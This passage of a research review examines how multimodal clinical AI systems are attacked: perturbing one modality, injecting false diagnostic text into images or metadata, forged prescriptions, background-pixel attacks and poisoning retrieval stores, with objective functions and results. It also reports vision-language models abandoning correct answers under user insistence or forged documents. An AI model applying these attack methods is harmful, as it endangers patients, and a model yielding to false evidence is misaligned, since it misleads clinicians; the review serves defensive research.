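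Attacks may also require less expertise than before. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses AI agents to test clinical models for weaknesses, including vulnerability to altered inputs. Until recently, specialists did this work. A hospital could use such an agent to find the sensitive parts of its own model before anyone else does.

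## Does an unaltered modality protect the prediction?

An unaltered modality protects the prediction only if its influence toward the correct answer outweighs the altered modality's influence away from it. In the standard fused models that researchers have attacked, it often doesn't. Most of these experiments used video, driving scenes, or chest X-rays with their reports. The evidence for notes combined with tables is less direct, because those studies measured how much a model relies on each modality without attacking it.

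### The arithmetic of fusion

Take a late-fusion model that adds raw scores instead of probabilities:

*score = 0.8 × text + 0.4 × tables*

A positive score is a prediction that the patient will return to hospital, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability. Suppose the invented patient's discharge summary gets a text score of +2 and her structured data gets +1. The total is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, which gives a probability of 0.88.

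Someone now rewrites the summary to leave out the kidney injury, and the text score drops to −1.5. The total becomes −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, a probability of 0.31, and the prediction flips. Her creatinine values are unchanged and still point toward a return, but they add only 0.4 to the total.

The prediction survives as long as the total stays above zero. With the tables at +1, this requires

*0.8 × text + 0.4 > 0, so text > −0.5*

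An edit that lowered the text score to −0.4 would therefore have failed to change the prediction. In general, for the prediction to hold, the altered text score must stay above −(*w*_tables / *w*_text) × tables, where *w* is a weight.

To change the prediction, the attacker has to lower the text score by 2.0 / 0.8 = 2.5, which is the original total divided by the weight on text. A drop of 2 would have been enough against a model that read only the summary, so the structured data increased the required drop by a quarter, which is modest protection. An attacker who altered the structured data instead would have to lower its score by 2.0 / 0.4 = 5, from +1 to −4.

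All of this assumes the unaltered modality is right. If the patient's structured data had scored −1, the original total would have been 1.2, and a drop of 1.5 in the text score would have flipped the prediction. That drop is smaller than the attacker would need if the model had no structured data.

Averaging probabilities limits the damage from altering one modality, but the protection is weak when there are only two. Suppose the hospital acts on any probability above 0.5 and the attacker can push the text probability close to zero. The average is then roughly the tables' probability times their weight, which can exceed 0.5 only if the tables have more than half the weight. In that case, the note has less than half the weight and can't protect against altered tables. With equal weights, neither modality can protect the prediction if the other is altered. With three equally weighted modalities,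 the two unaltered ones keep the prediction above 0.5 if their probabilities average more than 0.75. An attacker with a small perturbation budget may be unable to push a probability that close to zero.

The same reasoning covers many early-fusion models. If a model joins the features end to end and applies a single linear layer, its output is still a sum with one contribution from each modality. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, used this to prove a bound for two modalities. The smallest change to modality *i* that can flip the prediction is at least

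*(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (cᵢτᵢ)*

Here ζ is a modality's margin, meaning how far its features lie on the correct side of the line between the right answer and the closest alternative. *c* is the margin's weight in the total, β is a constant, and τ is the most that the margin can move per unit of change in the input. The numerator is the same whichever modality the attacker chooses, so which one is the better target depends only on the denominator. In the running example the numerator is 2.0. If changing one word could move the text score by at most 0.5, the attacker would need to change at least 2.0 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 5 words. Five may not be enough, because this is only a lower bound.

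Ordinary training tends to make the problem worse. A model that finds one modality informative relies on it and learns less from the others. Their margins stay small, which lowers the numerator, and the preferred modality gets a large *c*, which raises the denominator for attacks on it. Yang and Wei's team observed this effect on Kinetics Sounds, a collection of video clips with sound, where attacks on the sound did more damage than attacks on the picture, both under ordinary training and under three training methods meant to make models robust.

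In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) derived a bound of the same form for weighted late fusion. Larger margins in each modality make the fused model's prediction harder to change. But they tested their models with random noise and blanked-out text, so their experiments are only weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

### Experiments on video and driving data

Researchers had some reason to expect an unaltered modality to protect the prediction. A car's colour and thermal cameras record the same street, so the thermal image should correct a corrupted colour image. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, using a network that labels each region of a street scene from both images.

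In their results, an untouched thermal image gave some protection against the smaller perturbation but almost none against the larger one. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 10 on a scale of 255, the network kept 53 per cent of its original score after an attack on the colour image alone and 35 per cent after an attack on both images. When the limit was 40, the figures were 29 and 27 per cent.

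If an attacker alters one of three modalities, the two unaltered ones might outweigh it. Yang and Lin's team tested this on kitchen videos (picture, motion and sound), road scenes (a colour image and two kinds of depth map) and clips of film reviews (video, audio and text). The team used ordinary training for the fused models, which combined the features of all three modalities. For comparison, it also trained models on only the two modalities the attacker did not alter.

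| Task and measure | Altered modality | Before attack | After attack | Model without that modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, accuracy (%) | Picture | 30.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| Detecting cars, average precision | Colour image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| Positive or negative review, accuracy (%) | Text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 |

The last column shows that two depth maps are enough to find nearly all the cars that the full model finds, so the model failed despite having the information it needed. Discarding the altered modality would have given better results in all three tasks. Late fusion by averaging did about as badly, scoring 0.0, 12.6 and 35.5 after the same attacks.

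The film reviews are the closest of these tasks to a readmission model, since the answer is yes or no and text carries the most information. Altering the text lowered accuracy to 39.5 per cent, which is below chance, so the attack was reversing predictions. A reviewer's opinion can depend on one word, though, so some of the replacements may have changed the review's meaning, as in the attacks on discharge summaries. Altering the audio lowered accuracy to 56.9 per cent, and altering the video lowered it to 51.2 per cent.

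The kitchen result is probably more extreme than a hospital should expect. The model has to pick the right combination from 126 verbs and 331 nouns, and with so many close alternatives, even a small disturbance can change its top answer. The unaltered modalities still had some effect. When the model averaged outputs, the correct verb was still among its top five in 58.1 per cent of clips after an attack on the picture, compared with 25.0 per cent when it joined features. Before the attack, both figures were about 86 per cent.

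Yang and Lin's team also tested a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the fusion and never saw the other modalities. This attacker computed the perturbation against a separate model of a single modality, then fed the altered input to the fused model. Accuracy on kitchen actions still fell below 0.5 per cent. A compromised dictation service would be in a similar position. If the finding carries over to clinical data, the service's lack of access to the laboratory values wouldn't protect the hospital much.

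Keeping the modalities separate for longer does seem to help. In a further experiment, the model had to recognise an action from several frames of one video, and the attacker altered only one frame. One design joined the raw frames before extracting any features, and its accuracy with five frames fell from 70.9 to 22.5 per cent. The other processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs, and its accuracy fell only from 73.5 to 67.0 per cent. With two frames, the second design's accuracy fell further, from 72.4 to 46.9 per cent. The first design was probably more vulnerable because early mixing lets the altered frame distort the features that the network extracts from the unaltered ones.

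Averaging worked well here, where frames from one video are nearly identical, so four unaltered frames all strongly support the same answer. It failed badly on the kitchen clips, where sound alone identifies the action only 12.1 per cent of the time. The parts of a hospital record probably fall somewhere in between. A creatinine series overlaps a lot with a sentence about kidney injury but hardly at all with one about the patient's home life.

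### Chest X-rays and their reports

*Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct medical test. It used 3,999 chest X-ray examinations from Indiana University, each with a frontal image, a side image and text from the radiologist's report. The model classified each examination as normal or abnormal.

The researchers compared three designs, all using the image network SE-ResNet-154 and a BERT model trained on clinical notes. The early-fusion model joined 4,096 image features with 768 text features, passed them through one linear layer, and was trained as a single model. For the late-fusion model, the researchers trained the image and text models separately, froze them, and trained a small final layer on their outputs. The third design added the two models' outputs without training the combination.

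The image attacks used either one gradient step or ten and changed each pixel by up to 0.03 or 0.2 of the full range. The researchers chose the larger limit because it is extreme. The text attacks either replaced words with synonyms or deleted half the words. The researchers tried synonym rates of 20 and 40 per cent but don't state which rate produced the published score.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds. The last column shows the score of the image or text model alone under the same attack.

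| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Added outputs | Attacked model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94 | 93.73 | 91.88 | |
| Image, one step, 0.03 | 93.65 | 93.32 | 84.45 | 49.28 |
| Image, one step, 0.2 | 83.48 | 79.05 | 48 | 0 |
| Image, ten steps, 0.03 | 90.54 | 92.25 | 14.65 | 0 |
| Image, ten steps, 0.2 | 18.67 | 83.51 | 3.97 | 0 |
| Text, synonyms | 49.6 | 33.04 | 57.22 | 37.32 |
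| Text, half the words deleted | 79.94 | 79.68 | 80.66 | 81.08 |
| Image (ten steps, 0.03) and synonyms | 12.54 | 31.34 | 0.7 | |

The unaltered text gave the two trained designs, early and late fusion, good protection against image attacks. At the smaller limit, the ten-step attack reduced the image model's score to zero, while both fusion designs stayed above 90. At the larger limit, late fusion still scored 83.51, but early fusion's score collapsed.

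Late fusion probably withstood the attack because its final layer had learned to give the images little weight. A transfer experiment by Mozhegova and colleagues supports this. The score of the design that adds outputs fell to zero on images altered to mislead the late-fusion model. Both designs combine separately trained image and text models, so the altered images had evidently misled the image model completely, and the late-fusion model gave that model's output little weight.

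A model that ignores its images must rely on its text, and the synonym attack exploited that reliance. Late fusion, the best design against strong image attacks, scored lowest against altered text (33.04), while added outputs, the worst design against those image attacks, scored highest (57.22). This follows from the arithmetic: shifting weight from images to text makes image attacks harder and text attacks easier, so no choice of fixed weights is good against both.

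The late-fusion score is lower than the 37.32 of the text model alone, so the two unaltered X-rays did not protect the prediction. The four-point gap may be chance, since the published scores have no error estimates. But the researchers also describe their image model as poor, and an unaltered modality that is often wrong can make the combined prediction worse.

Some of the scores in the table are also less impressive than they look. About 64 per cent of the examinations are abnormal. If F1 is calculated with "abnormal" as the positive class, as is usual, a program that labels every examination abnormal would score about 78. The scores near 80 after deleting half the words would then be barely better than using no model, and late fusion's 83.51 would not be far above 78.

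Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining modalities can make a model more robust. Their results support this for attacks on the images, but only partly for attacks on the text. Early fusion and adding outputs both beat the text model under synonym replacement, but late fusion did not, and none of the three beat it when half the words were missing. The conclusion is therefore too broad, and there are two reasons to discount even the part that the results support.

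One is that the text comes close to stating the answer. The researchers joined three sections of each report: the reason for the examination, the findings, and the impression (the radiologist's conclusion). A typical impression in the data is "No acute cardiopulmonary disease". The labels also come from the reports. According to *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*, a review of the field, annotators first sorted the Indiana reports into normal and not normal, then coded the abnormalities. *RTEX*, a system for ranking and captioning X-ray examinations, uses tags that two trained coders assigned to each report and counts an examination as abnormal if it has at least one abnormality tag.

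A model given the impression has something close to the label, so it can still predict the label when the image is ruined. But a hospital would want to use such a model before the radiologist has written the report, when there is no impression yet. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when one modality nearly contains the answer than about how images and text support each other.

Removing the most revealing phrases doesn't clearly fix this. In *CheXFuse*, Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026) trained a fused model for the same task on 2,129 of the Indiana examinations. They used only the findings section and, in one version, blanked out phrases such as "lungs are clear" along with many diagnostic words. F1 was 95.79 with the original findings and 95.60 with the blanked ones, a negligible difference on a test set of 211 cases. The images may have made up for the missing words.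 But normal reports consist largely of stock sentences, which are still easy to recognise with their last words blanked out, so the text may have revealed nearly as much as before.

The other reason is the poor quality of the synonyms. The successful attacks that Mozhegova and colleagues print include phrases no radiologist would accept, such as "cold-shoulder megacardia" and "Pleural infinite are unmortgaged". The software took its synonyms from WordNet, a general dictionary database, apparently without regard to context. "Clear" can mean free of debt, so the pleural spaces became "unmortgaged", and it can mean to give permission, so the lungs in the same report "are authorize".

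The synonym scores therefore show that strange words can badly disrupt the model, but not how it would respond to a fluent false report, which is what a competent attacker would write. Such a report might do more damage, since a phrase like "Large left pleural effusion" plainly states a disease and contains nothing that would lead the model to discount it.

### How reliance varies by condition

Nobody in these experiments altered a note given to a model that also reads laboratory values. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and Wu, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It removed modalities from a fused model of intensive-care patients and measured how much worse the model performed. This is masking rather than an attack, because the note is missing, not false.

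The data are MIMIC-IV stays that have all three modalities: hourly vital signs and laboratory values, clinical notes, and chest X-rays. One model predicted death from 6,677 stays, and another predicted which of 25 conditions a patient had from 11,230 stays. Hooman and colleagues left out discharge summaries because they name the conditions, which is the kind of leak the Indiana experiment allowed.

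The model separates its evidence into ten routes. Three carry one modality each, six carry ordered pairs (such as notes interpreted using laboratory values, or laboratory values interpreted using notes), and one combines all three modalities. For each patient and condition, the model computes a weight for each route. To mask a modality, the researchers switched off every route that used it and rescaled the remaining weights, without retraining the model.

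The effect depended heavily on the condition. These are some of the F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | All three modalities | Without images | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Liver diseases | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Respiratory failure | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
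| Renal failure | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Essential hypertension | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The invented patient's three diagnoses fall under the last three rows, where the model performs only slightly worse without the notes. This is expected for hypertension because blood pressure is in the structured data. The other two results are more surprising, since the model's 17 structured variables include neither creatinine nor electrolytes. Part of the explanation may be that these conditions are common. A program that flagged every patient would score about 0.60 for hypertension and 0.61 for fluid and electrolyte disorders. By contrast, a stroke leaves little trace in vital signs or a chest X-ray, so the model can hardly detect it without notes. Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model may be picking up particular keywords in the notes.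 If so, an attacker would need to change only those words.

Adding a modality doesn't always help, even when nobody has tampered with it. The model's area under the curve for predicting death was 0.80 with all modalities, 0.76 with structured data alone, and 0.74 with structured data and notes. The researchers kept the structured data in every pair they tested because, they reasoned, intensive-care units always have it. But available data can still be wrong, and they didn't test how well the model would predict from notes and images together if the structured data were wrong.

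Masking results can make a model look safer than it is. In the worked example, deleting the patient's summary would leave a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60, so the prediction would not change, but altering the summary lowered the probability to 0.31. The film reviews show the same gap in real data, with 69.8 per cent accuracy without text and 39.5 per cent with altered text. Altering a modality does more harm than removing it because the model gives the false evidence the modality's usual weight instead of receiving no evidence from it.

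So the small drop for renal failure doesn't mean that a false note about the kidneys would be harmless. Six of the ten routes include the notes, and all six would stay active if the record contained a false note. A large drop is easier to interpret. If the model can barely recognise a stroke without notes, even a hospital that discarded a note it knew was false would have little left to predict from.

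A model could in principle do something between trusting a modality and discarding it. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, give each modality a reliability weight *r* between 0 and 1, which the model computes afresh for every patient. Each modality also has a precision τ, which is high when its evidence is specific. The influence of modality *k* on the combined estimate is

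*r_k τ_k / (τ₀ + sum of r_m τ_m over all available modalities)*

where τ₀ is the precision of the model's starting assumption. Suppose τ₀ is 1, the notes have precision 4 and the structured data 3, and both have *r* = 1. The notes' influence is then 4 / 8 = 0.5. If *r* for the notes fell to 0.1, their influence would be 0.4 / 4.4, or about 0.09, and a false note could do little.

It is hard to make *r* fall when it should. Palo and colleagues tested their model on two clinical tasks, one of which was predicting death from structured data, measurements over time, X-rays and text. They corrupted the inputs in ways the model hadn't seen in training, though not adversarially. Only some modalities' weights changed appropriately, and under severe corruption the weights could fail altogether.

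A deliberate attack would be even harder for this design to handle. The model computes each modality's reliability weight from that modality's features alone. An altered note therefore affects its own weight, and a well-written false note may look as reliable as a true one.

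## How do language and vision-language models handle a false note or label?

General-purpose language models often accept a false statement in a clinical note, and vision-language models often follow a false label even when the image contradicts it. Some mention the contradiction but still give the wrong answer. Warning the model helps in some experiments but has almost no effect in others.

Most of the evidence comes from medical images with text. The main study of clinical notes altered discharge summaries but didn't pair them with laboratory values, so its records only partly resemble the invented patient's.

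### Evidence and instructions in one context

A fixed classifier, such as the readmission model, has a separate input for each modality and a fixed set of possible outputs. A language model receives everything as one sequence, called its context. The context can hold the hospital's standing instructions, the user's question, the discharge summary, and a table of creatinine values written out as text. A vision-language model also accepts images, which an encoder converts into features in the same sequence. Both kinds of model write their answers a word or part of a word at a time.

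In late fusion, averaging limits a note's influence, but a language model has no fixed weight for each modality, so one sentence can decide the whole answer.

It also means that text can act as an instruction. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) describes a trust boundary between system and user messages, which define the task, and documents and other retrieved material, which only supply data. But the model receives both as text, and how well it separates them depends on its training and the surrounding software. An attack that gets a model to treat data as an instruction is called prompt injection.

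Suppose a hospital asks a vision-language model whether the invented patient can safely restart ibuprofen. An attacker could add a false clinical statement to her summary, for example that her kidney function stayed normal. The attacker could also inject an instruction, which is a sentence telling the model which answer to give. If her record included a scan, a pixel-level perturbation could change how the model reads it without changing how it looks to a doctor. And if the system looks up similar cases before answering, the attacker could plant a false document among those cases without touching her record.

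False clinical statements in a patient's record are a harder problem than injected instructions, even if the instructions look more alarming. A model could in principle ignore every instruction it finds in a record, since a record has no need to contain any, but it can't ignore every clinical statement, because its task is to read them.

### False advice in discharge summaries

Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a large test of how models handle false statements in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They used real discharge notes from the MIMIC database, and two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each. In an example from Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also tested health myths from social media and short invented cases.

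The study covered nine models and more than a million prompts according to the press release, but 20 models and more than 3.4 million runs according to a trade-press summary, *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*.

The basic prompt asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. Even so, the models accepted the false advice in nearly half of the runs with discharge notes, compared with nearly a third across all the material, according to the trade-press summary. If a hospital asked a model only to summarise the note, it might well do worse without an instruction to look for errors.

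The researchers attribute much of this to the confident clinical style of the notes. They may be right, but the false claims also differed between the sources. Some of the advice in the notes sounds fairly harmless, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a laboratory test, whereas one of the social-media myths involved putting garlic in the rectum. Isolating the effect of style would require putting the same claim into both kinds of text.

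Presenting a claim as the view of an authority made models more likely to accept it, while presenting it as popular opinion cut acceptance to about one run in eight. A claim that an attacker inserts into a discharge summary carries authority without any added framing.

Larger models accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 per cent on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25 per cent. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent and the small model Gemma-3-4b-it more than 60 per cent. Medical specialisation did not guarantee a low rate, and DHInsights reports that models built for medicine accepted 30 to 55 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the trend with size suggests that the best current models would accept fewer of these claims.

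That improvement may not carry over to false statements about a particular patient. The cold-milk advice conflicts with medical knowledge, so a model that knows more medicine is more likely to reject it. But to catch a false claim that the invented patient's kidney function stayed normal, the model has to compare the claim with her creatinine values, because medical knowledge alone doesn't show the error.

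BlackDoctor's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by False Medical Info* describes another Mount Sinai experiment, with 300 medical questions that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. Six chatbots elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82 per cent of cases, and a one-line caution in the prompt reduced this sharply. A caution can help when the model can recognise that the test doesn't exist, but it too gives the model no new information about which of two plausible statements is true.

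### False labels beside and inside images

One false field in a record can determine how a model judges an image. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether medical images were authentic or synthetic. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the medical model MedGemma. The researchers used 1,200 authentic chest X-rays and skin images, and made an AI-edited copy of each that showed a different diagnosis. Each image came with a few facts about the patient and the findings. They then added a field for the image's source and varied only that field.

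When the field described an authentic image as AI-edited, accuracy fell by an average of 61.1 percentage points. MedGemma-27B's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent to zero on one set of chest X-rays, and that of the Gemini models also fell to nearly zero. A vaguer label, stating only that AI had preprocessed the image, had a weaker effect. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy collapsed on all three sets of authentic images, while that of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B fell much less.

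Someone committing insurance fraud would want the opposite error, with the model accepting a synthetic image as real. Labelling synthetic images as coming from a hospital changed average accuracy little, mainly because many models already mistook most of them for real ones. But among the synthetic images that the models had correctly identified, the hospital label reversed 46 to 75 per cent of the classifications, depending on the dataset.

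Following the label is not clearly a malfunction, because the prompt asked for a judgement based on all the evidence, and a person who read that an image had been edited with AI would probably believe it. But the result shows that the models give the label far more weight than the image, which is dangerous if an attacker can write the label.

Text inside the image file can have the same effect. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their ordinary web interfaces in April 2026. The 52 close-up images of skin lesions were half melanomas and half harmless moles, with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. The team added one word giving the opposite diagnosis to a corner of the image, the file's metadata, or both. They ran each version through each model three times.

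Adding the word cut accuracy from between 58.3 and 62.2 per cent to zero in seven of the nine combinations of model and method, and to 0.6 and 1.9 per cent in the other two. The researchers call this prompt injection, but a single diagnostic word is hardly an instruction. It works more like a false label that the model treats as a specialist's finding.

Nothing in the output revealed the conflict. On average, the models' stated confidence stayed the same or rose slightly, and their descriptions of the patient and the lesion barely changed. Before the attack, the three repeated answers for each image disagreed for 15 to 25 per cent of the images, but afterwards they agreed on the same wrong diagnosis at least 98 per cent of the time. A safety check that treated agreement between repeated answers as a sign of reliability would have approved almost all the errors. But the required answer format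 had no field for reporting a contradiction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have reported one if allowed to.

The models could hardly read the images to begin with, which makes the fall to zero less informative. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent on this sample, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even without an attack. Relying on a written diagnosis is reasonable when a model can get little from the image. The attacker also knew the correct answer every time. The study doesn't show how much a false diagnosis would affect a model that could read the image well.

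Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*. Ten vision-language models looked for tumours in 600 brain MRI studies, with a median accuracy of 0.69. When the researchers placed a visible false radiology report in the image, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan. Text that the models could read but human reviewers could not see lowered median accuracy to 0.43.

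The researchers then added defensive prompts in several stages. Under the hidden-text attack, median accuracy recovered to 0.56, and the median share of tumour-free scans that the models classified as tumours fell from 0.84 to 0.67. That share had been 0.41 before any attack, so the prompts reversed less than half of the increase. Three models still classified every tumour-free scan as a tumour. Outside medicine, *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that extracting an image's text separately and marking it as untrusted cut the success rate of injected instructions from 47 to 21 per cent on GPT-5.5, from 47 to 6 per cent on Opus 4.7, and from 85 to 5 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

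Models may follow the text over the image so often partly because they use images less than their test scores suggest. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* cites an experiment called MIRAGE, in which models answered public questions about medical images almost as accurately with the images removed. They may have seen the questions in training, or the wording may have revealed the answers. Trained classifiers can rely on text just as heavily. In *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning*, report text alone gave an area under the curve of 0.9955, perhaps because the reports contained the diagnosis.

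### When a model notices the contradiction

A model can detect a false document and still follow it. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models with at most 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-4B. The models answered 400 yes/no questions about real CT, MRI and X-ray images. If a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a forged prescription stating the wrong answer. The scan remained available to the model throughout.

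The models abandoned 80.1 per cent of their correct answers. Much of this was due to the user's insistence, since the models also often abandoned correct answers when there was no prescription. The prescription itself raised the share of abandoned answers from 45.9 to 89.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one script, but lowered it from 77.7 to 50.9 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B with another, apparently because the suspicious document made that model re-examine the image.

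In 915 of the 3,232 conversations with a prescription, the model rejected the prescription in words while its answer was still correct. It later changed its answer in 40 per cent of these. The rate was 77 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some replies contradicted themselves. In one, Qwen3-VL-8B called the prescription fictional and noted that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, yet gave the prescription's answer.

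Some conversations included a sentence in the system prompt disclosing that all the documents were synthetic. Under one script, this disclosure lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share of abandoned answers from 77.8 to 47.3 per cent in conversations without a prescription, but only from 50.9 to 44.5 per cent in conversations with one. Under a different script, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share from 89.4 to 99.6 per cent. The sentence also stated that the answers would not affect real care, which may have made the models less careful. The forgery had placeholder names and only a yes or no as its diagnosis, so a more convincing one could be harder to reject.

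Chiu and colleagues found a similar split between what a model reads in an image and what it answers. Their prompt asked for two verdicts, one based on everything and one on the image alone. When the false label made a general-purpose or commercial model call an authentic image synthetic, its image-only verdict was often still "authentic". The medical models more often changed both verdicts. A hospital could use disagreement between the two verdicts as a warning sign, but the model gives its image-only verdict after reading the label, so that verdict is not fully independent of the label.

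Telling a model to ignore the source field mostly failed. The researchers compared this instruction with two alternatives, using only cases in which the label had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The first alternative was to show the model the image without any record. In the second, GPT-5-mini picks out fields that could settle the question by themselves. The tested model then answers again with those values replaced by "Unknown", and also answers from the image alone. If the replacement changes the answer and the model isn't highly confident in its image-only answer, the procedure uses the answer from the edited record. Otherwise it uses the image-only answer.

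| Model and images | Told to ignore the field (% correct) | Image alone (% correct) | Full procedure (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, public chest X-rays | 17.2 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| MedGemma-27B, skin images | 1.8 | 92.6 | 99.8 |
| MedGemma-27B, children's chest X-rays | 28.3 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lingshu-7B, public chest X-rays | 11.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Lingshu-7B, skin images | 15.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
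| Lingshu-7B, children's chest X-rays | 51.2 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

Removing the false text provides most of the benefit and is simpler than the full procedure. But the scores probably overstate how well both alternatives work. The 488 affected cases in the first row match the number of authentic X-rays that MedGemma-27B had classified correctly before the label was added, so they are probably all authentic. A model that called every image authentic would score 100 per cent on such a set.

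The benefit of falling back on the image also depends on how well the model can interpret it. In the dermoscopy study, doing so would have restored accuracy to about 60 per cent. A hospital can't just discard a suspect discharge summary, because it may be the only record of why a doctor stopped a drug.

### Changes to the pixels

Pixel-level attacks don't need readable words. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents one called MedFocusLeak. It finds the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis and leaves it unchanged, then selects up to ten patches of background and changes each pixel there by at most 16 on a scale of 255.

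The attack builds its target from a blank image with a false diagnosis written on it. It adjusts the background patches until several freely available image encoders represent them much as they represent that target. In effect, it gives the patches some of the meaning of a written label without visible writing. A further term in the loss shifts the model's attention from the diagnostic region to the background:

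*attention loss = log(attention on the diagnostic region) − log(attention on the background)*

Minimising this makes the model rely more on the altered patches. The attacker needs no access to the target model, because perturbations that mislead the public encoders often mislead other models too.

The researchers scored each attack from 0 to 1. An attack scores high if the altered image still resembles the original and a language model acting as judge finds a wrong but plausible diagnosis in the output.

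| Target used to design the perturbation | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Text only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Image and text | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that joint alterations work better than single ones. This is true for designing the perturbation, but the attacked model receives an altered image in all three rows of the table. "Text" refers to the false diagnosis that guides the search, and the attacker doesn't alter any text in a patient's record. The table therefore isn't evidence that changing both a scan and its note works better than changing the scan alone. It does suggest that a false diagnosis in words guides the alteration of an image better than another image does.

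In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) altered chest CT scans together with their accompanying text prompts. Two report-writing models then left out real findings, such as nodules, or invented ones.

In the MedFocusLeak experiments, the model received only an image and a prompt, with no laboratory values or earlier notes that could have contradicted the altered scan. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model with the full record would have caught the error. Cleaning the images with random noise or a learned compression method weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

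### False evidence from retrieval

Many medical systems look up relevant documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever converts the patient's image or question into a list of numbers, finds the stored cases with the most similar lists, and adds them to the model's context. This is meant to base the answer on real cases, but it also lets people who can add to the store influence answers about patients whose records they never alter.

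Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with MedThreatRAG, an attack described in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*. Their attacker can't read the existing store but can submit new pairs of images and reports, for example through a periodic update. The main attack creates pairs in which the report contradicts the image. It searches for the image and text that maximise

*λ₁ · similarity(image, text) + λ₂ · log P(wrong answer)*

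where the two λs set the balance. The first term makes the image and text look like a match to the retriever, and the second makes the pair likely to mislead the model that writes the answer. The pair can thus look consistent to the software while a radiologist would see that the report is wrong.

The researchers tested two older models, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and Qwen-VL, on questions about the Indiana University chest X-rays and the larger MIMIC-CXR collection. These are the F1 scores, with the attacks at a poisoning rate of 35 per cent:

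| Retrieved material | LLaVA-Med, Indiana | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, Indiana | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.00 | 88.37 | 53.63 | 75.54 |
| Clean | 79.02 | 91.45 | 72.46 | 85.98 |
| False images | 67.17 | 84.22 | 64.14 | 76.54 |
| False text | 53.73 | 86.28 | 60.42 | 72.34 |
| Both | 51.36 | 74.93 | 57.35 | 68.19 |

The largest fall is 27.66 points, for LLaVA-Med on the Indiana images. False text alone accounts for about 25 of those points, so contradictory pairs added little there. They mattered more on MIMIC-CXR, where the combined attack lowered LLaVA-Med's score by 16.5 points, more than the sum of the falls from false images alone and false text alone. In three of the four columns, the model scored lower under the combined attack than it did with no retrieval. But 35 per cent is a lot of poisoned material for an attacker who can contribute only occasionally.

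The system included a second model that re-ranked the retrieved pairs before passing them to the answering model. It checked whether each pair was relevant to the question but did not check whether the report was true. In one example in the paper, LLaVA-Med correctly identified a dense area in the right lower lung, but after the poisoning it described the lungs as clear. Zuo and colleagues recommend rejecting pairs whose text doesn't follow from the image. A check based on the same similarity measure that the attack maximises would probably miss the poisoned pairs.

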